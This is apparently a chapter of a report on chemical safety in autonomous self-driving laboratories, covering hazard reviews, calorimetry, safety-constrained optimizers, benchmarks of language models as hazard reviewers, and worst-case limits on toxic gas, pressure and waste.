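A chemist walking past a rack may see a bulging septum, smell solvent, hear a hiss or spot rust around a fitting. A reaction that has turned brown may look wrong to the chemist even before they can explain why. *Safe-SDL* argues that autonomous laboratories need this kind of awareness built into their design, because nobody is there to notice such signs.

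People can notice hazards they never listed. In the two-laboratory argument, the software could not detect the weak caps from the yields, but a person in the room might have seen them bulge.

In a milder example from the Argonne work, some control samples lost their colour from the top down when the team first used a plate reader outside the glovebox. This pattern showed that air was seeping through the sealing film. An absorption reading through the whole depth of a well would have shown only fading, which was also what the experiment was designed to measure.

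Human senses have serious gaps, though. Nobody can see the pressure in a steel vessel. Some people cannot smell hydrogen cyanide, and hydrogen sulfide dulls the sense of smell at dangerous concentrations. Anyone who smells a toxic gas is also breathing it. In a busy laboratory, nobody watches every vial, even during the day.

The classifier in PREVENT comes closest to a chemist's sense that something looks wrong, because it learned what normal scenes look like. The same approach might work for bulging caps or corroded fittings if a laboratory collected enough pictures of undamaged ones, but it could detect only faults visible from the camera's position.

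### Running overnight

Universities already have rules for experiments that continue after the chemist leaves. Oklahoma State University's *Unattended Experiments* tells staff to arrange periodic checks and to confirm that no power or water outage is scheduled. Heated oil baths need a device that cuts the power if they get too hot. A notice by the experiment must explain the hazards and the emergency shutdown, and a sign on the door must give the name and phone number of the person responsible. The university also asks for automatic shutoffs wherever possible and, when toxic substances are in use, for containment in case a service such as cooling water fails.

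After two hot-plate incidents, the University of Chicago's *Hot Plate Lessons Learned* (2021) added advice to always watch the initial heating. It also recommends that researchers leave the reaction conditions and an emergency contact with any unattended reaction.

These rules suit an experiment whose conditions stay the same all night. An optimizer may start a new reaction every 20 minutes, each with its own initial heating and a recipe chosen after the staff went home, so a paper notice would soon be wrong. The laboratory could instead show the current recipe on a screen by the door, and a person could approve the full range of conditions before leaving. Neither measure would reveal an unexpected by-product.

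Running day and night also removes the quiet hours in which people inspect equipment. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 216 Fire in processing plant laboratory* describes a fume cupboard at an industrial site that was in such continuous use that staff never had a break to maintain its chemical-resistant surface. The fire-retardant coating on the rear panel deteriorated, and the plastic underneath caught fire while the laboratory was dissolving samples in acid. The fire destroyed the laboratory but injured nobody. The report does not describe a robotic laboratory, but a robot that works every night could wear out the equipment around it in the same way.

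However, autonomous laboratories have the large benefit that nobody is next to the reaction when it goes wrong. The researcher at UCLA who opened an oven door to cool an overheating vessel was hurt because she was watching it closely. If the same vessel had burst inside an empty, shielded enclosure, it would have damaged equipment instead of injuring her. For a small vial, I expect this separation to prevent more injuries than a watchful chemist would.

 

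Automation protects people less when they have to step in. *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) says that enclosures and interlocks, which shut equipment down or block access when conditions are unsafe, reduce accidental exposure. It also says that automated systems still depend on people for setup, supervision and frequent intervention. According to King, technicians load plates, replace pipette tips, move samples and clear faults. A technician who opens the enclosure to clear a fault may find a leaked vial or a reaction that has stalled while still hot. Stopping the robot can also create a hazard. Wattoo and colleagues point out that a halted arm may be left holding a volatile substance where someone can bump into it.

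### How little a clean record shows

A laboratory that has run for months without an accident may reasonably feel safe, but the statistics are weaker than they look. Suppose every run has the same probability *p* of an accident and the runs are independent. The chance of no accidents in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

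Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the accident rate is 1%. A robot that completes 58 runs a day reaches that number in just over five days, yet at a 1% accident rate it would average about four accidents a week. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 clean runs are too few to establish that. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs, or about 17 months of uninterrupted work.

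Vials that share a rack are not independent. If 300 vials ran in 15 racks of 20, and a faulty heater or a bad batch of caps would affect a whole rack, the record is closer to 15 trials than to 300. The bound is then about 18%.

The runs also have to be comparable, but an optimizer deliberately changes the conditions. Suppose 280 of the 300 clean runs took place at or below 65 °C and only 20 at 76 °C. The bound for the hotter runs alone is about 14%. If they gave the best yields, the software will choose more of them, and the 1% bound will no longer apply. Wear also makes runs less comparable. The corroding needle in the earlier example had 200 clean runs, which would suggest a leak rate below 1.5%, but it was likely to leak in run 201.

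A clean safety record also shows only that nobody noticed an accident. If a laboratory has no instrument for detecting hydrogen cyanide, 300 runs without a recorded release provide very little evidence of how often the gas escaped.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of safety monitors. PREVENT missed no hazards in 30 hazardous runs, but the upper bound on its miss rate is still nearly 10%, and that bound holds only for hazards like those in the test.

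### Accident reports

Published accounts of serious accidents in autonomous chemistry laboratories are hard to find. The mishaps that researchers do describe are mostly mechanical. Besides the plate that the Argonne robot picked up, Wattoo and colleagues mention glass doors that broke because a programmer forgot the command to open them. Pilon and colleagues report tubing that partly clogged when protein came out of solution. These reports contain little about toxic gas, pressure or waste.

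Ordinary laboratories have a much fuller public record of incidents than autonomous ones. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Incidents and Lessons Learned* lists a fluorine leak, a pressure vessel failure and a death from hydrofluoric acid, and it points to similar collections at other universities. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) calls for safeguards against everything from near misses to catastrophic failures, but there seems to be no comparable public collection for autonomous laboratories.

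Accident reports may be scarce because autonomous laboratories are still few and often use tiny amounts of material. Many of their accidents may also hurt nobody, and some groups may not disclose their failures. Readers can't tell these explanations apart from the published record, because laboratories rarely state how many runs they completed without trouble. Without that number, readers can't calculate an accident rate, even when no accidents have been reported.

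## Finding hazards before the experiment runs

Because there are few recorded accidents to learn from, the staff of an autonomous laboratory have to look for hazards before the robot starts. They can question each step of the plan, look up the chemicals, test small samples or ask a language model to read the recipe. Any of these methods might reveal headspace pressure or a toxic by-product, but somebody still has to turn the finding into a rule or measurement that the optimizer can use.

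### A HAZOP of one heating step

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) as a structured examination of a process to find problems that could endanger people or equipment, or stop the process working efficiently. A small team divides the process into steps and writes down what each step should do. It then combines guide words, such as "no", "more" and "other than", with quantities such as temperature and flow. Each combination describes a deviation, and the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what to do about it.

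Take the step in which the robot heats the capped vials at 60 °C for two hours while shaking them. Part of the worksheet might look like this:

| Deviation | Possible cause | Possible consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| More temperature | The software requests 85 °C, or the block's sensor works loose | High vapour pressure or a runaway reaction | Fit a separate cut-off to the heater |
| More pressure | The reaction gives off gas | The cap or glass fails | Find out which gases the reaction can make |
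| No shaking | The motor stops | Reagents collect in separate layers, then react all at once when shaking resumes | Cool the vials before restarting the motor |
| More time | The robot jams with the heater on | Slow side reactions continue | Switch off the heater after a fixed time |
| Something as well as the intended contents | The needle carries over an earlier sample, or the product decomposes | Unexpected gas or a toxic by-product | Search the literature for side reactions |
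| A solvent other than the intended one | Somebody loads the wrong bottle | Different vapour pressure and different reactions | Have the robot scan the label |

"No flow" would come up in the dosing step, where a blocked needle could leave out a reagent. Finding these hazards doesn't require a sensor inside the vial. The row on shaking shows what the method adds, because a team looking only at yields and temperature limits would have little reason to think about a stopped motor.

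An optimizer makes the review harder, because a HAZOP normally starts from one intended way of running the process. If the software may choose any temperature up to 85 °C, the team has to review 85 °C as part of the plan. Five variables, each at its highest or lowest setting, give 32 extreme recipes. The most hazardous recipe may not be among them, since a side reaction can peak at an intermediate reagent ratio.

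The guide words also raise questions without answering them. In 2018, "as well as" would have led a team to ask what else might form when Oxyma is mixed with DIC, but the team could not have looked up the answer, which is hydrogen cyanide.

### Looking up the chemicals

A compatibility database can answer some of those questions. CAMEO Chemicals, a free tool from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and Environmental Protection Agency, sorts a list of chemicals into groups that react in similar ways, such as strong oxidizing acids or alcohols. It then predicts whether each pair is compatible, incompatible or a reason for caution, and names the likely dangers of mixing them, such as heat or a toxic gas. Because it works from groups, it can flag pairs that nobody has reported mixing. It would flag nitric acid with ethanol, the mixture that probably burst the waste bottle at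 Texas Tech in October 2011.

The tool checks chemicals in pairs. It does not account for how much of each there is, how hot the mixture will get or whether the vial is sealed. It also cannot warn about a by-product that nobody has entered.

False alarms are another problem in a reaction search. The robot mixes reagents because they react, so a warning that an acid and an amine will give off heat may only describe the intended reaction. Staff who dismiss that warning in every run may also dismiss a warning about a real hazard. The tool is more useful for the waste bottle, where nothing is supposed to react.

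The National Academies' *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011) says that most written safety plans give only general procedures for handling chemicals, so people planning an experiment need further sources on the particular substances involved.

### Testing a small sample

Calorimetry measures heat from the actual mixture, so it can reveal a reaction that no database contains. In differential scanning calorimetry, the instrument warms a few milligrams of sample at a steady rate and records how much heat the sample absorbs or gives off. From this record, the chemist can read the temperature at which decomposition becomes noticeable and the energy it releases per gram.

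Suppose a reaction mixture sits in a heating block at 60 °C and starts to decompose at 150 °C. The intended reaction releases 100 joules per gram of mixture, and it takes 2 joules to warm each gram by one degree. If no heat escaped, the mixture would warm by 100 ÷ 2 = 50 °C and reach 110 °C, which is 40 °C below the decomposition temperature. Doubling the concentration roughly doubles the heat, so the mixture could reach 160 °C and begin to decompose, even though the block temperature is the same in both runs.

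The decomposition temperature depends on the test method, as it did for DMSO. A common rule of thumb is to stay 100 °C below the value from a fast scan. For pure DMSO the rule works, but the limit it gives, about 178 °C, is only about 7 °C below the 185 °C at which Deguchi saw a runaway after six days. The rule fails for DMSO with sodium hydride, which Yang found gives off gas from 39 °C, unless the chemist also tests that mixture.

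Calorimetry misses hazards that involve little heat, such as the trace of cyanide from Oxyma. An ordinary scan also does not measure pressure, so detecting gas requires a closed cell with a pressure gauge.

### How complete the list is

Most serious accidents with reactive chemicals involve hazards that somebody has already described. In 2002 the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published *Improving Reactive Hazard Management*. It covered 167 serious incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. More than 90% of the incidents involved hazards already documented in literature available to the industry. Incompatible chemicals accounted for 36% of the incidents, runaway reactions for 35%, and materials sensitive to heat or impact for 10%.

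Howard Fawcett, an early advocate of safety at the American Chemical Society, had made the same complaint decades earlier. *Chemical Safety Ecosystem of the American Chemical Society* (2026) quotes his account of why the society set up a safety committee in 1963. In his account, after a predictable accident injured a qualified chemist, people would ask for wider circulation of "previously ignored knowledge".

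A hazard can be unknown to the team but known to science. As far as the literature shows, nobody knew between 2009 and 2019 that combining Oxyma and DIC produces cyanide. Since 2019, a team that misses this hazard has failed to look it up. The valsartan contamination falls in between, because chemists had long known that nitrites and certain amines form nitrosamines, but nobody had applied that knowledge to the traces of an amine in this process. Searching for each ingredient's possible reactions might have revealed the hazard, but searching for the drug's name would not have.

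The Board's 90% figure is a good reason for a laboratory to search the literature, but it does not mean a search will find 90% of the hazards in a new experiment. The incidents came mostly from industry, which uses the same chemicals for years, while a self-driving laboratory may make compounds nobody has made before. The sample also consists of serious accidents, so it would not include a contaminant that causes cancer decades later. Even a documented hazard may be hard to find for someone who does not know what to search for.

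Good measurements of how many hazards a HAZOP catches are hard to find. To calculate a catch rate, researchers need a complete list of the hazards, which is what the review is trying to produce. They can compare the review with later accidents, but those reveal only the hazards that have caused accidents so far.

Two teams reviewing the same plan separately could estimate how many hazards they have both missed, using a method from ecology for counting animals. Suppose team A finds 20 hazards, team B finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. Team A found 12 of B's 15, or 80%. If it finds 80% of all hazards, the total is about 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25. Together the teams have listed 23, so about two remain.

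That estimate assumes every hazard is equally easy to find, and it can be badly wrong when some are obvious. Suppose any competent team would have found the 12 shared hazards. Among the obscure hazards, A found eight and B found three, with none in common. For these alone, the calculation divides by zero, and the number of hazards still missing could be very large. Hazards unknown to science are a worse problem, because both teams will miss them however carefully they work.

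A second team is still worthwhile, especially if its members have different training. For example, an engineer might think of the hazard from the stopped motor, and a peptide chemist might think of the cyanide. The American Chemical Society's *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* is meant to help researchers see the value of advice from people with other experience. The guide was written after a recommendation from the Chemical Safety Board.

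### From the list to the optimizer

The simplest way to use a finding is to forbid the conditions it rules out. *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* (Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues, 2022) extends the optimizer Gryffin to do this. The user writes a function that takes any proposed recipe and returns "feasible" or "infeasible". The software can evaluate this function without running an experiment, whereas SafeOpt has to learn its constraint functions from measurements.

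The motivating example was a search over temperature and solvent. Most tools at the time assumed that every temperature could go with every solvent. A range of 10 to 100 °C suits water, but tetrahydrofuran boils at 66 °C, so the user needs to set a lower maximum for that solvent alone. A user can also exclude dangerous combinations of reagents and conditions.

In one version, Gryffin draws random candidates and discards the forbidden ones. It improves the rest in small steps and stops when the next step would break a rule. Another version moves forbidden candidates back to the edge of the permitted region. The robot may therefore run an experiment right at a limit, so a chemist who thinks 70 °C is dangerous should set the limit some way below it.

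A rule that limits the recipe needs no sensor and protects against any hazard the chemist can describe in terms of the recipe, including headspace pressure. However, the rule has to be correct. If the vial fails at 64 °C and the rule permits 65 °C, the software will not detect the mistake until a vial breaks.

Some expert knowledge is hard to turn into explicit rules. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* describes software that shows a person several candidates, with the predicted performance and uncertainty of each, and lets them choose. A chemist could reject a recipe that looks wrong before working out why. In a simulated cell culture with eight variables, the method beat ordinary Bayesian optimization when the expert had perfect knowledge of the field. Real experts know less, and one would have to be available, even at night,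 whenever the next recipe had to be chosen.

### Learning from failed runs

When nobody knows which conditions will cause an experiment to fail, the optimizer can learn from failed runs. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of doing this when the only information from a failed run is that it failed, for example because a synthesis produced nothing or a sample was too fragile to measure.

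The software fits two models: one predicts the objective, and the other is a classifier that estimates the probability that a recipe will work. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the acquisition score by that probability. In the earlier example, the candidate at 85 °C had an expected improvement of 3.1 points and the one at 62 °C had 2.2. If the classifier gives them a 40% and a 95% chance of working, the scores become about 1.2 and 2.1, and the software now picks 62 °C. Another method considers only recipes whose chance of working exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.

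One of the benchmarks used existing calculations on 1,276 possible perovskites, crystalline materials for solar cells. Only 111 were stable, and just seven of those had the desired electronic properties. Each method searched until it found one of the seven, and the researchers repeated each search 100 times. These average counts follow from the percentages they report:

| Method | Materials tried | Unstable ones among them |
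|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 174 | 156 |
| Ignore failures | 114 | 99 |
| Record each failure as the worst result so far | 54 | 43 |
| Require a predicted 50% chance of stability | 52 | 39 |

Using the classifier led to about 60 fewer failed attempts than ignoring failures did. Hickman and colleagues report about 180 fewer, which cannot be right because the average search that ignored failures took only 114 attempts in total. The third method, which used no classifier, did almost as well.

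On four mathematical test problems with continuous variables, only 3% to 9% of that third method's trials failed, the lowest rate on three of the four, but it tended to avoid good conditions close to bad ones. The same method had misled the droplet-imaging campaign in *La Agente Óptima*. In a drug-design benchmark, where most molecules could be made, the strategy of ignoring failures found the best molecule soonest.

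All of this is sensible for a failed measurement. A synthesis that yields nothing uses up some reagent and an hour of robot time, and its position helps the software avoid similar failures. The paper explicitly assumes that failures are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic".

An explosion does not fit that assumption. Even the best method in the table had 39 failures before it succeeded, and no laboratory can accept 39 burst vials. The classifier also cannot prevent the first explosion, because until a vial bursts, its data contain only successful runs and don't show where the danger begins. A burst vial could also damage its neighbours and the robot, which would end the campaign.

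Learning from failures also requires detecting them. If a run gives a 96% yield but releases hydrogen cyanide that no one detects, it goes into the data as a success. The classifier then rates similar recipes as more likely to be safe.

Chemists can get around the first problem by letting the failure happen somewhere harmless. Decomposing a few milligrams in a calorimeter's metal pan gives them much of the information an exploding vial would. Cambrex's *Thermally Hazardous 1,3-Dioxolane Coupling Reaction Made Safer by Employing Process Safety Data* describes a project with Pfizer that used calorimetry in roughly this way. The project's chemists needed to join catechol to 3-butyn-2-ol, a useful but thermally hazardous reagent, using a ruthenium catalyst. They first optimized the reaction by hand and got a good yield but a poor safety profile.

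They then ran a planned set of experiments across the relevant conditions, with differential scanning calorimetry results and measures of productivity among the outputs. This let them choose conditions that balanced safety against yield, and the results carried over well to a small flow reactor. As far as the team knew, nobody had reported using process safety data as an output in this kind of study before.

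An optimizer could turn the same data into a constraint function, for example the decomposition temperature minus the highest temperature the mixture could reach. Each new recipe would need its own scan, which would slow the robot down, and the scan would not measure toxicity.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read every recipe the optimizer proposes, at any hour, and has been trained on far more chemistry literature than any review team has read. It should therefore be good at catching the most common kind of omission, a hazard that is in the literature but unknown to the team.

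The best-known test, *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written laboratory scenarios. The team tested 19 models on it. GPT-4o answered up to 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, but when models had to list the hazards in a scenario, none reached 70%. Given a scenario about heating ethanol and toluene in open containers, GPT-4o repeatedly mentioned the risk of fire but left out burns and the harm from breathing the vapour.

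GPT-4o-mini scored highest at listing hazards (68%), partly because it wrote longer lists. When Zhou and colleagues fixed the number of hazards each model could name, the larger GPT-4o did better. A laboratory also has to choose how long a list to use, since a longer list catches more hazards but takes longer to check. Giving the models extra reference documents often lowered their scores.

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 164 tasks using pictures from a robot's cameras. GPT-5.2 scored 76% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 92% for people. On the safety part that required it to produce its own answers, it scored 54%, compared with 87% for people. Some of that gap comes from vision, because transparent glassware is hard to recognize in a picture. A model that reads only the recipe would not have that difficulty.

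The most recent scores, from October 2026, are in *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has 756 questions based on real laboratory records, including photographs and chromatograms. Models had to identify what was happening in an experiment, what might have caused it or what to do next. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the eight models, at 45.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 43.6%.

People also scored low on this test. On a subset of 100 questions, participants with PhDs averaged 45.9%, undergraduates 31.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 43.7%. A model that nearly matches a PhD chemist on such questions is a useful second reader, and laboratories can already use stronger models than those tested. But the test covers laboratory judgement in general, so a high score would not by itself show that a model is good at finding hazards.

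Two tests from outside chemistry come closer to the job of a HAZOP team. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry. The models often wrote plausible accounts of a hazard but left out details of the situation that made it dangerous. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) gave five older models readings from several sensors. They almost always noticed when one reading passed its limit, but gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high and each was still within its limit. A hot, concentrated, nearly full vial could be dangerous even if its temperature, concentration and volume were each within their limits.

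### What the checks in real systems cover

Existing laboratory systems that use language models mostly check whether the robot can carry out the plan. AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a typed description of an experiment into instructions for a robotic workstation. According to R&D World, the developers tested 20 versions of the software on five experiments, running each version ten times. The robot itself carried out two of the five experiments in full.

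Before the plan reaches the robot, AutoLabs sends it back to the language model with a checklist. The model checks units, transfers between plates, delays and timing, and the choice of solvent, and it can repeat these checks until it finds no more errors. Checks without a checklist were better at finding wrong amounts of chemicals, though they sometimes added needless steps. The published checklist has no item on whether the mixture might give off gas or form something toxic.

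A person also reviews the plan, but that isn't a complete safeguard either. An expert working with AutoLabs got much better results than the software alone, but still missed some errors, including an omitted stirring speed and cap settings on the wrong plate. Non-experts who answered the software's questions got worse results than the software did alone.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) is more explicit about this limit. Its agent, running on Claude Opus 5, chose which samples to analyse from a plate of oxidation reactions that people had prepared. Automatic checks blocked or delayed 12 of 465 actions, for reasons such as a full queue or a repeated request. The paper describes these checks as "operational rather than chemical", because they do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. It suggests adding a separate chemical-safety agent, El Agente Seguro, to assess the hazards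 before a person approves the campaign.

*LabGuard* (2026) checks for chemical hazards by turning written safety rules into automatic checks that run while the robot works. Most of its 203 original rules come from safety manuals and standard hazard statements, and experts wrote 50 specifically for LabGuard. The checks could stop a robot from breaking a rule that a technician might forget, but only if someone has already written that rule.

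The benchmarks have the same bias towards known hazards. Zhou and colleagues drew their material from textbooks, the World Health Organization and the US workplace-safety regulator. Sun and colleagues score answers against 14 kinds of unsafe condition and 12 patterns of hazard. Li and colleagues revised or dropped any question whose evidence left the answer unclear. These methods are reasonable, since examiners need to know the right answer, but a model that correctly predicted a hazard nobody had described would get no credit for it.

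Wang, Tyrin and colleagues (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, came closest to testing models on new chemistry. They asked 13 models to predict the outcomes of reactions from their own laboratory's unpublished data. The leading models did well on basic questions about molecules but significantly worse on these reactions. Predicting a by-product takes similar skill and may be harder, because chemists publish less about what went wrong. Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, note that existing chemical data sets lack records of failed experiments.

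Laboratories could build a better test from their own unpublished near misses. They would give a model the recipe as it stood before the incident and ask what might go wrong, then count how often it named the actual cause and how many false warnings it gave. Predicting the cyanide from Oxyma today would be weak evidence that a model can find new hazards, because the 2019 paper is probably in its training data.

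## Limiting harm without measuring the hazard

A review team or a language model may miss a reaction that nobody has described. But any reaction can use only the atoms the robot has loaded, so the amounts in the vials limit how much gas, heat or toxic product the reaction can make. A laboratory can calculate those limits beforehand and design its enclosures and vents around them, without measuring the hazard during the run.

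### A ceiling from the amounts loaded

If a run uses *n* moles of a reagent, and each molecule can release at most *k* molecules of a gas, the run cannot produce more than *kn* moles of that gas. This worst-case bound does not depend on the temperature, solvent or catalyst, so it still holds when the optimizer changes them.

If each well of a 96-well plate holds 0.1 mmol of a reagent that could release at most one molecule of hydrogen cyanide per molecule of reagent, the plate could release at most 96 × 0.1 = 9.6 mmol, or about 260 mg. A mole of gas takes up about 24.5 litres at room temperature, so this is 0.235 litres of gas. Spread evenly through an unventilated 2 m³ (2,000-litre) enclosure, it would reach about 117 ppm.

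That is more than twice the 50 ppm considered immediately dangerous. NIOSH's *Hydrogen cyanide* lists a recommended short-term limit of 4.7 ppm for workers and a legal US limit of 10 ppm averaged over the working day. The National Research Council's *Hydrogen Cyanide* (2002) puts the level for life-threatening effects at 27 ppm over ten minutes and 15 ppm over an hour. According to NIOSH's *Cyanides (as CN)*, 110 to 135 ppm might be fatal after half an hour to an hour. About 20% of people are genetically unable to smell the gas.

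A real plate would probably release far less. At the 0.94% conversion that Erny and colleagues measured after 20 hours, using one solvent and one reagent ratio, the plate would give about 1.1 ppm. The ceiling is about a hundred times higher, but it holds for every recipe the software might try.

The laboratory can also work backwards from a concentration limit to the amount of reagent the enclosure may contain. The concentration stays below 4.7 ppm even in the worst case if the enclosure contains no more than 0.38 mmol, which is enough for three wells at 0.1 mmol each or 96 wells at 4 micromoles each. The software can check such a limit before a run, and Stenger and colleagues call safety straightforward when constraints are known in this way.

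The limit fails if the robot doses more than the recipe specifies, perhaps because of a software bug or a sticking pump. Putting no more than the permitted total into the stock bottle is more dependable, because the robot then cannot exceed that total even if the software or pump malfunctions.

### How much the calculation needs to know

Somebody has to know that the reagent can release hydrogen cyanide, so this calculation would not have helped with Oxyma and DIC before 2019.

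Counting atoms requires less knowledge. Each molecule of hydrogen cyanide contains one nitrogen atom, so a well cannot make more cyanide molecules than it has nitrogen atoms. Oxyma and DIC each have two nitrogen atoms per molecule, so 0.1 mmol of each could supply at most 0.4 mmol of cyanide, even through an undiscovered reaction. The amino acid would add a little more. But 1 mL of DMF contains about 13 mmol of nitrogen, and including it makes the limit more than 30 times as high. The chemist can exclude the solvent by assuming it is inert, but a similar assumption about DMF may have been wrong in the valsartan process.

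The chemist also has to think of cyanide in the first place. A calculation that didn't depend on this would assume that everything in the wells turns into the most toxic substance on some list. The lowest figure in NIOSH's *Immediately Dangerous To Life or Health (IDLH) Values* is 0.12 ppm, or 0.28 mg per cubic metre, for methyl isocyanate. The 2 m³ enclosure could then hold only 0.56 mg of material, or about 6 micrograms per well, which is too little for most reaction searches.

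A generic ceiling on gas volume can be practical. Every gas except the noble gases has at least two atoms per molecule at room temperature, so a molecule of DMSO, which has ten atoms, can produce at most five molecules of gas. If all 96 wells held 1 mL of DMSO and every molecule produced five molecules of gas, the gas would take up about 165 litres once it had cooled. A vented 2,000-litre cabinet could handle that volume if the gas came slowly enough, but the wells would burst long before that much gas had formed.

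### Ventilation, scrubbers and waste lines

A fan removes any gas, even one nobody has identified. Suppose the fan replaces the enclosure's air ten times an hour and the air mixes well. If all 9.6 mmol escaped at once, the concentration would fall from 117 ppm to 4.7 ppm in about 19 minutes. If the gas escaped evenly over 20 hours, the concentration would never exceed about 0.6 ppm.

These figures apply to gas that has left the wells. A capped well holds its gas until somebody opens it, and a person leaning over the plate could then breathe a concentration much higher than the enclosure's average. The robot should therefore open the caps inside the enclosure with the fan running, and the door should stay shut for a while afterwards.

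The exhaust also has to go somewhere safe. A scrubber passes it through a liquid that absorbs or reacts with certain gases. The ceiling sets the scrubber's minimum capacity. To neutralize 9.6 mmol of hydrogen cyanide, an alkaline scrubber needs at least 9.6 mmol of base, or about 10 mL of a 1 molar solution, plus a generous reserve because carbon dioxide from the air also uses up the base. A scrubber handles fewer gases than a fan does, and an alkaline one lets carbon monoxide through. Its used liquid also contains cyanide salts, which must not go into the acid waste.

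Separate waste lines prevent some mixtures even if the software's record is wrong. If acids and organic solvents leave through different tubes with incompatible connectors, a wrong command cannot send acid into the solvent bottle. Choosing the right line still requires knowing what each effluent contains.

### Pressure relief and shields

*Overpressure Prevention and Protection*, a chapter in a handbook on laboratory and pilot-plant safety, gives three usual ways to protect equipment from overpressure. Engineers can build the equipment to withstand the highest possible pressure, shut down whatever is raising the pressure, or fit a mechanical relief device. The chapter describes the first option as inherently safer and often practical at laboratory scale. A stronger vessel also avoids releases from a relief valve that opens too early. However, overheating lowers the vessel's pressure rating,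 and corrosion can create a weak spot.

Ordinary laboratory rules provide some of the same protection. The University of Auckland's *Reactions in Sealed Pressure Vessels* (2024) limits filling to half the vessel and recommends a quarter to a third, which leaves more room for gas. Staff must lower the fume hood's sash as far as possible, use a blast shield whenever they heat a sealed vessel, and let the vessel cool before opening it. A robot can follow the filling rule in every run.

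A bursting disc is a thin plate that breaks at a set pressure and lets the contents out. It responds to the total pressure, so it can protect the vessel against a gas that nobody predicted. Virginia Tech's *Small and Large Scale Vessels* requires relief devices to vent to a safe place and to open at or below the vessel's maximum working pressure. KAUST's *pressure safety* adds that the devices need enough capacity. A small opening may keep up with slowly forming vapour but not with a runaway reaction.

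Rupture discs worked as intended in two accidents at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In one, described in the university's *Failure of High-pressure Vessel*, a thermostat failed and left a reactor's heaters permanently on. The pressure rose until the disc broke, which kept the reactor from exploding. The hot mixture sprayed out hard enough to coat the ceiling. Nobody was nearby, but the university concludes that anyone who had been would have suffered serious injury.

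UC Santa Barbara's *Parr Bomb Explosion* describes an accident involving a steel vessel that contained acetic acid, polyethylene, a catalyst and pressurized oxygen. A researcher had placed it in a heated oil bath, behind a blast shield inside a fume hood, and left the laboratory. The vessel had a disc designed to burst at a pressure well below the one at which the vessel itself would fail. When the disc burst, the vessel and the shield stayed in place, but the disc flew upwards and broke the hood's roof panel in two. The sash cracked and hot silicone oil splashed inside the hood, but nobody was hurt.

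The disc had protected the vessel but not its surroundings. The university recommends a cage to catch the disc, and suggests a spring-loaded valve that opens at a lower pressure. It also recommends a second temperature probe that can cut the power independently. In an automated laboratory, a relief outlet should lead to a catch tank and a scrubber, because the discharge may otherwise hit the robot's cameras and wiring, and perhaps a technician, as it hit the ceiling in the other accident.

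The university blames the explosion on scaling up the experiment without the right calculations, and recommends working out the chemical energy of the oxygen and fuel. The amount of oxygen limits how much heat burning can release, because most organic compounds release roughly 420 kilojoules for each mole of oxygen they consume. For example, a hypothetical vessel with 100 mL of headspace filled with oxygen at 10 bar holds 0.04 moles of oxygen, which can release about 17 kilojoules, however much fuel is present. If 50 mL of acetic acid absorbed all of that heat, it would warm by about 160 °C. In practice the steel would absorb some of the heat, but the thermostat setting is still a poor guide to how hot the contents could get.

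### How far small quantities help

Tobias and Wahab's argument that small quantities limit most incidents is about how much damage an accident does, not how often accidents happen. They contrast chemicals with microorganisms, which can multiply after a release. The argument is largely right for a single vial.

The vial that lost its stopper at Oak Ridge illustrates this. The energy stored in compressed gas is roughly the excess pressure times the volume, divided by 0.4. The vial's 7 mL of headspace, at 5.2 bar above the outside pressure, therefore held about 9 joules, the energy of a 1 kg weight dropped from just under a metre. Hot liquid flashing into vapour would add more. The release could drive glass into somebody's eye, but a modest shield should stop it.

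The argument is weaker when the product is very toxic. The table uses NIOSH's danger levels and the same unventilated 2 m³ enclosure, on the assumption that each well holds 0.1 mmol of reagent and releases one molecule of gas per molecule of reagent.

| Gas | Immediately dangerous level | Wells needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 1,200 ppm | 982 |
| Hydrogen cyanide | 50 ppm | 41 |
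| Arsine | 3 ppm | 3 |
| Phosgene | 2 ppm | 2 |
| Methyl isocyanate | 0.12 ppm | 1 |

A single well would exceed the methyl isocyanate level tenfold. Small wells also offer less protection in large numbers, since a full plate could exceed the cyanide level even though no single well could come close.

Explosives can also do damage in small amounts. *Laboratory Explosion Accidents*, by Yang, Deng and Yang, collects 22 accidents in Chinese laboratories. In one, a flask exploded during the preparation of about 1.5 g of product, probably because leftover solvent had formed an explosive peroxide. In another, a student was using 3 mL of perchloric acid to break down a sample in a fume hood. The mixture exploded about five minutes after the student walked away, shattering the hood's toughened glass. Neither explosion hurt anyone, largely because nobody was close. The paper recommends small amounts,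 short storage times, shielding and distance, and an automated laboratory is well suited to keeping people at a distance.

Waste accumulates even when every run is tiny. A robot that empties 58 vials of 2 mL a day into a 4-litre waste bottle fills it in about five weeks. A 250 mL bottle would fill in just over two days, so staff would have to change it more often, but less waste could react at once.

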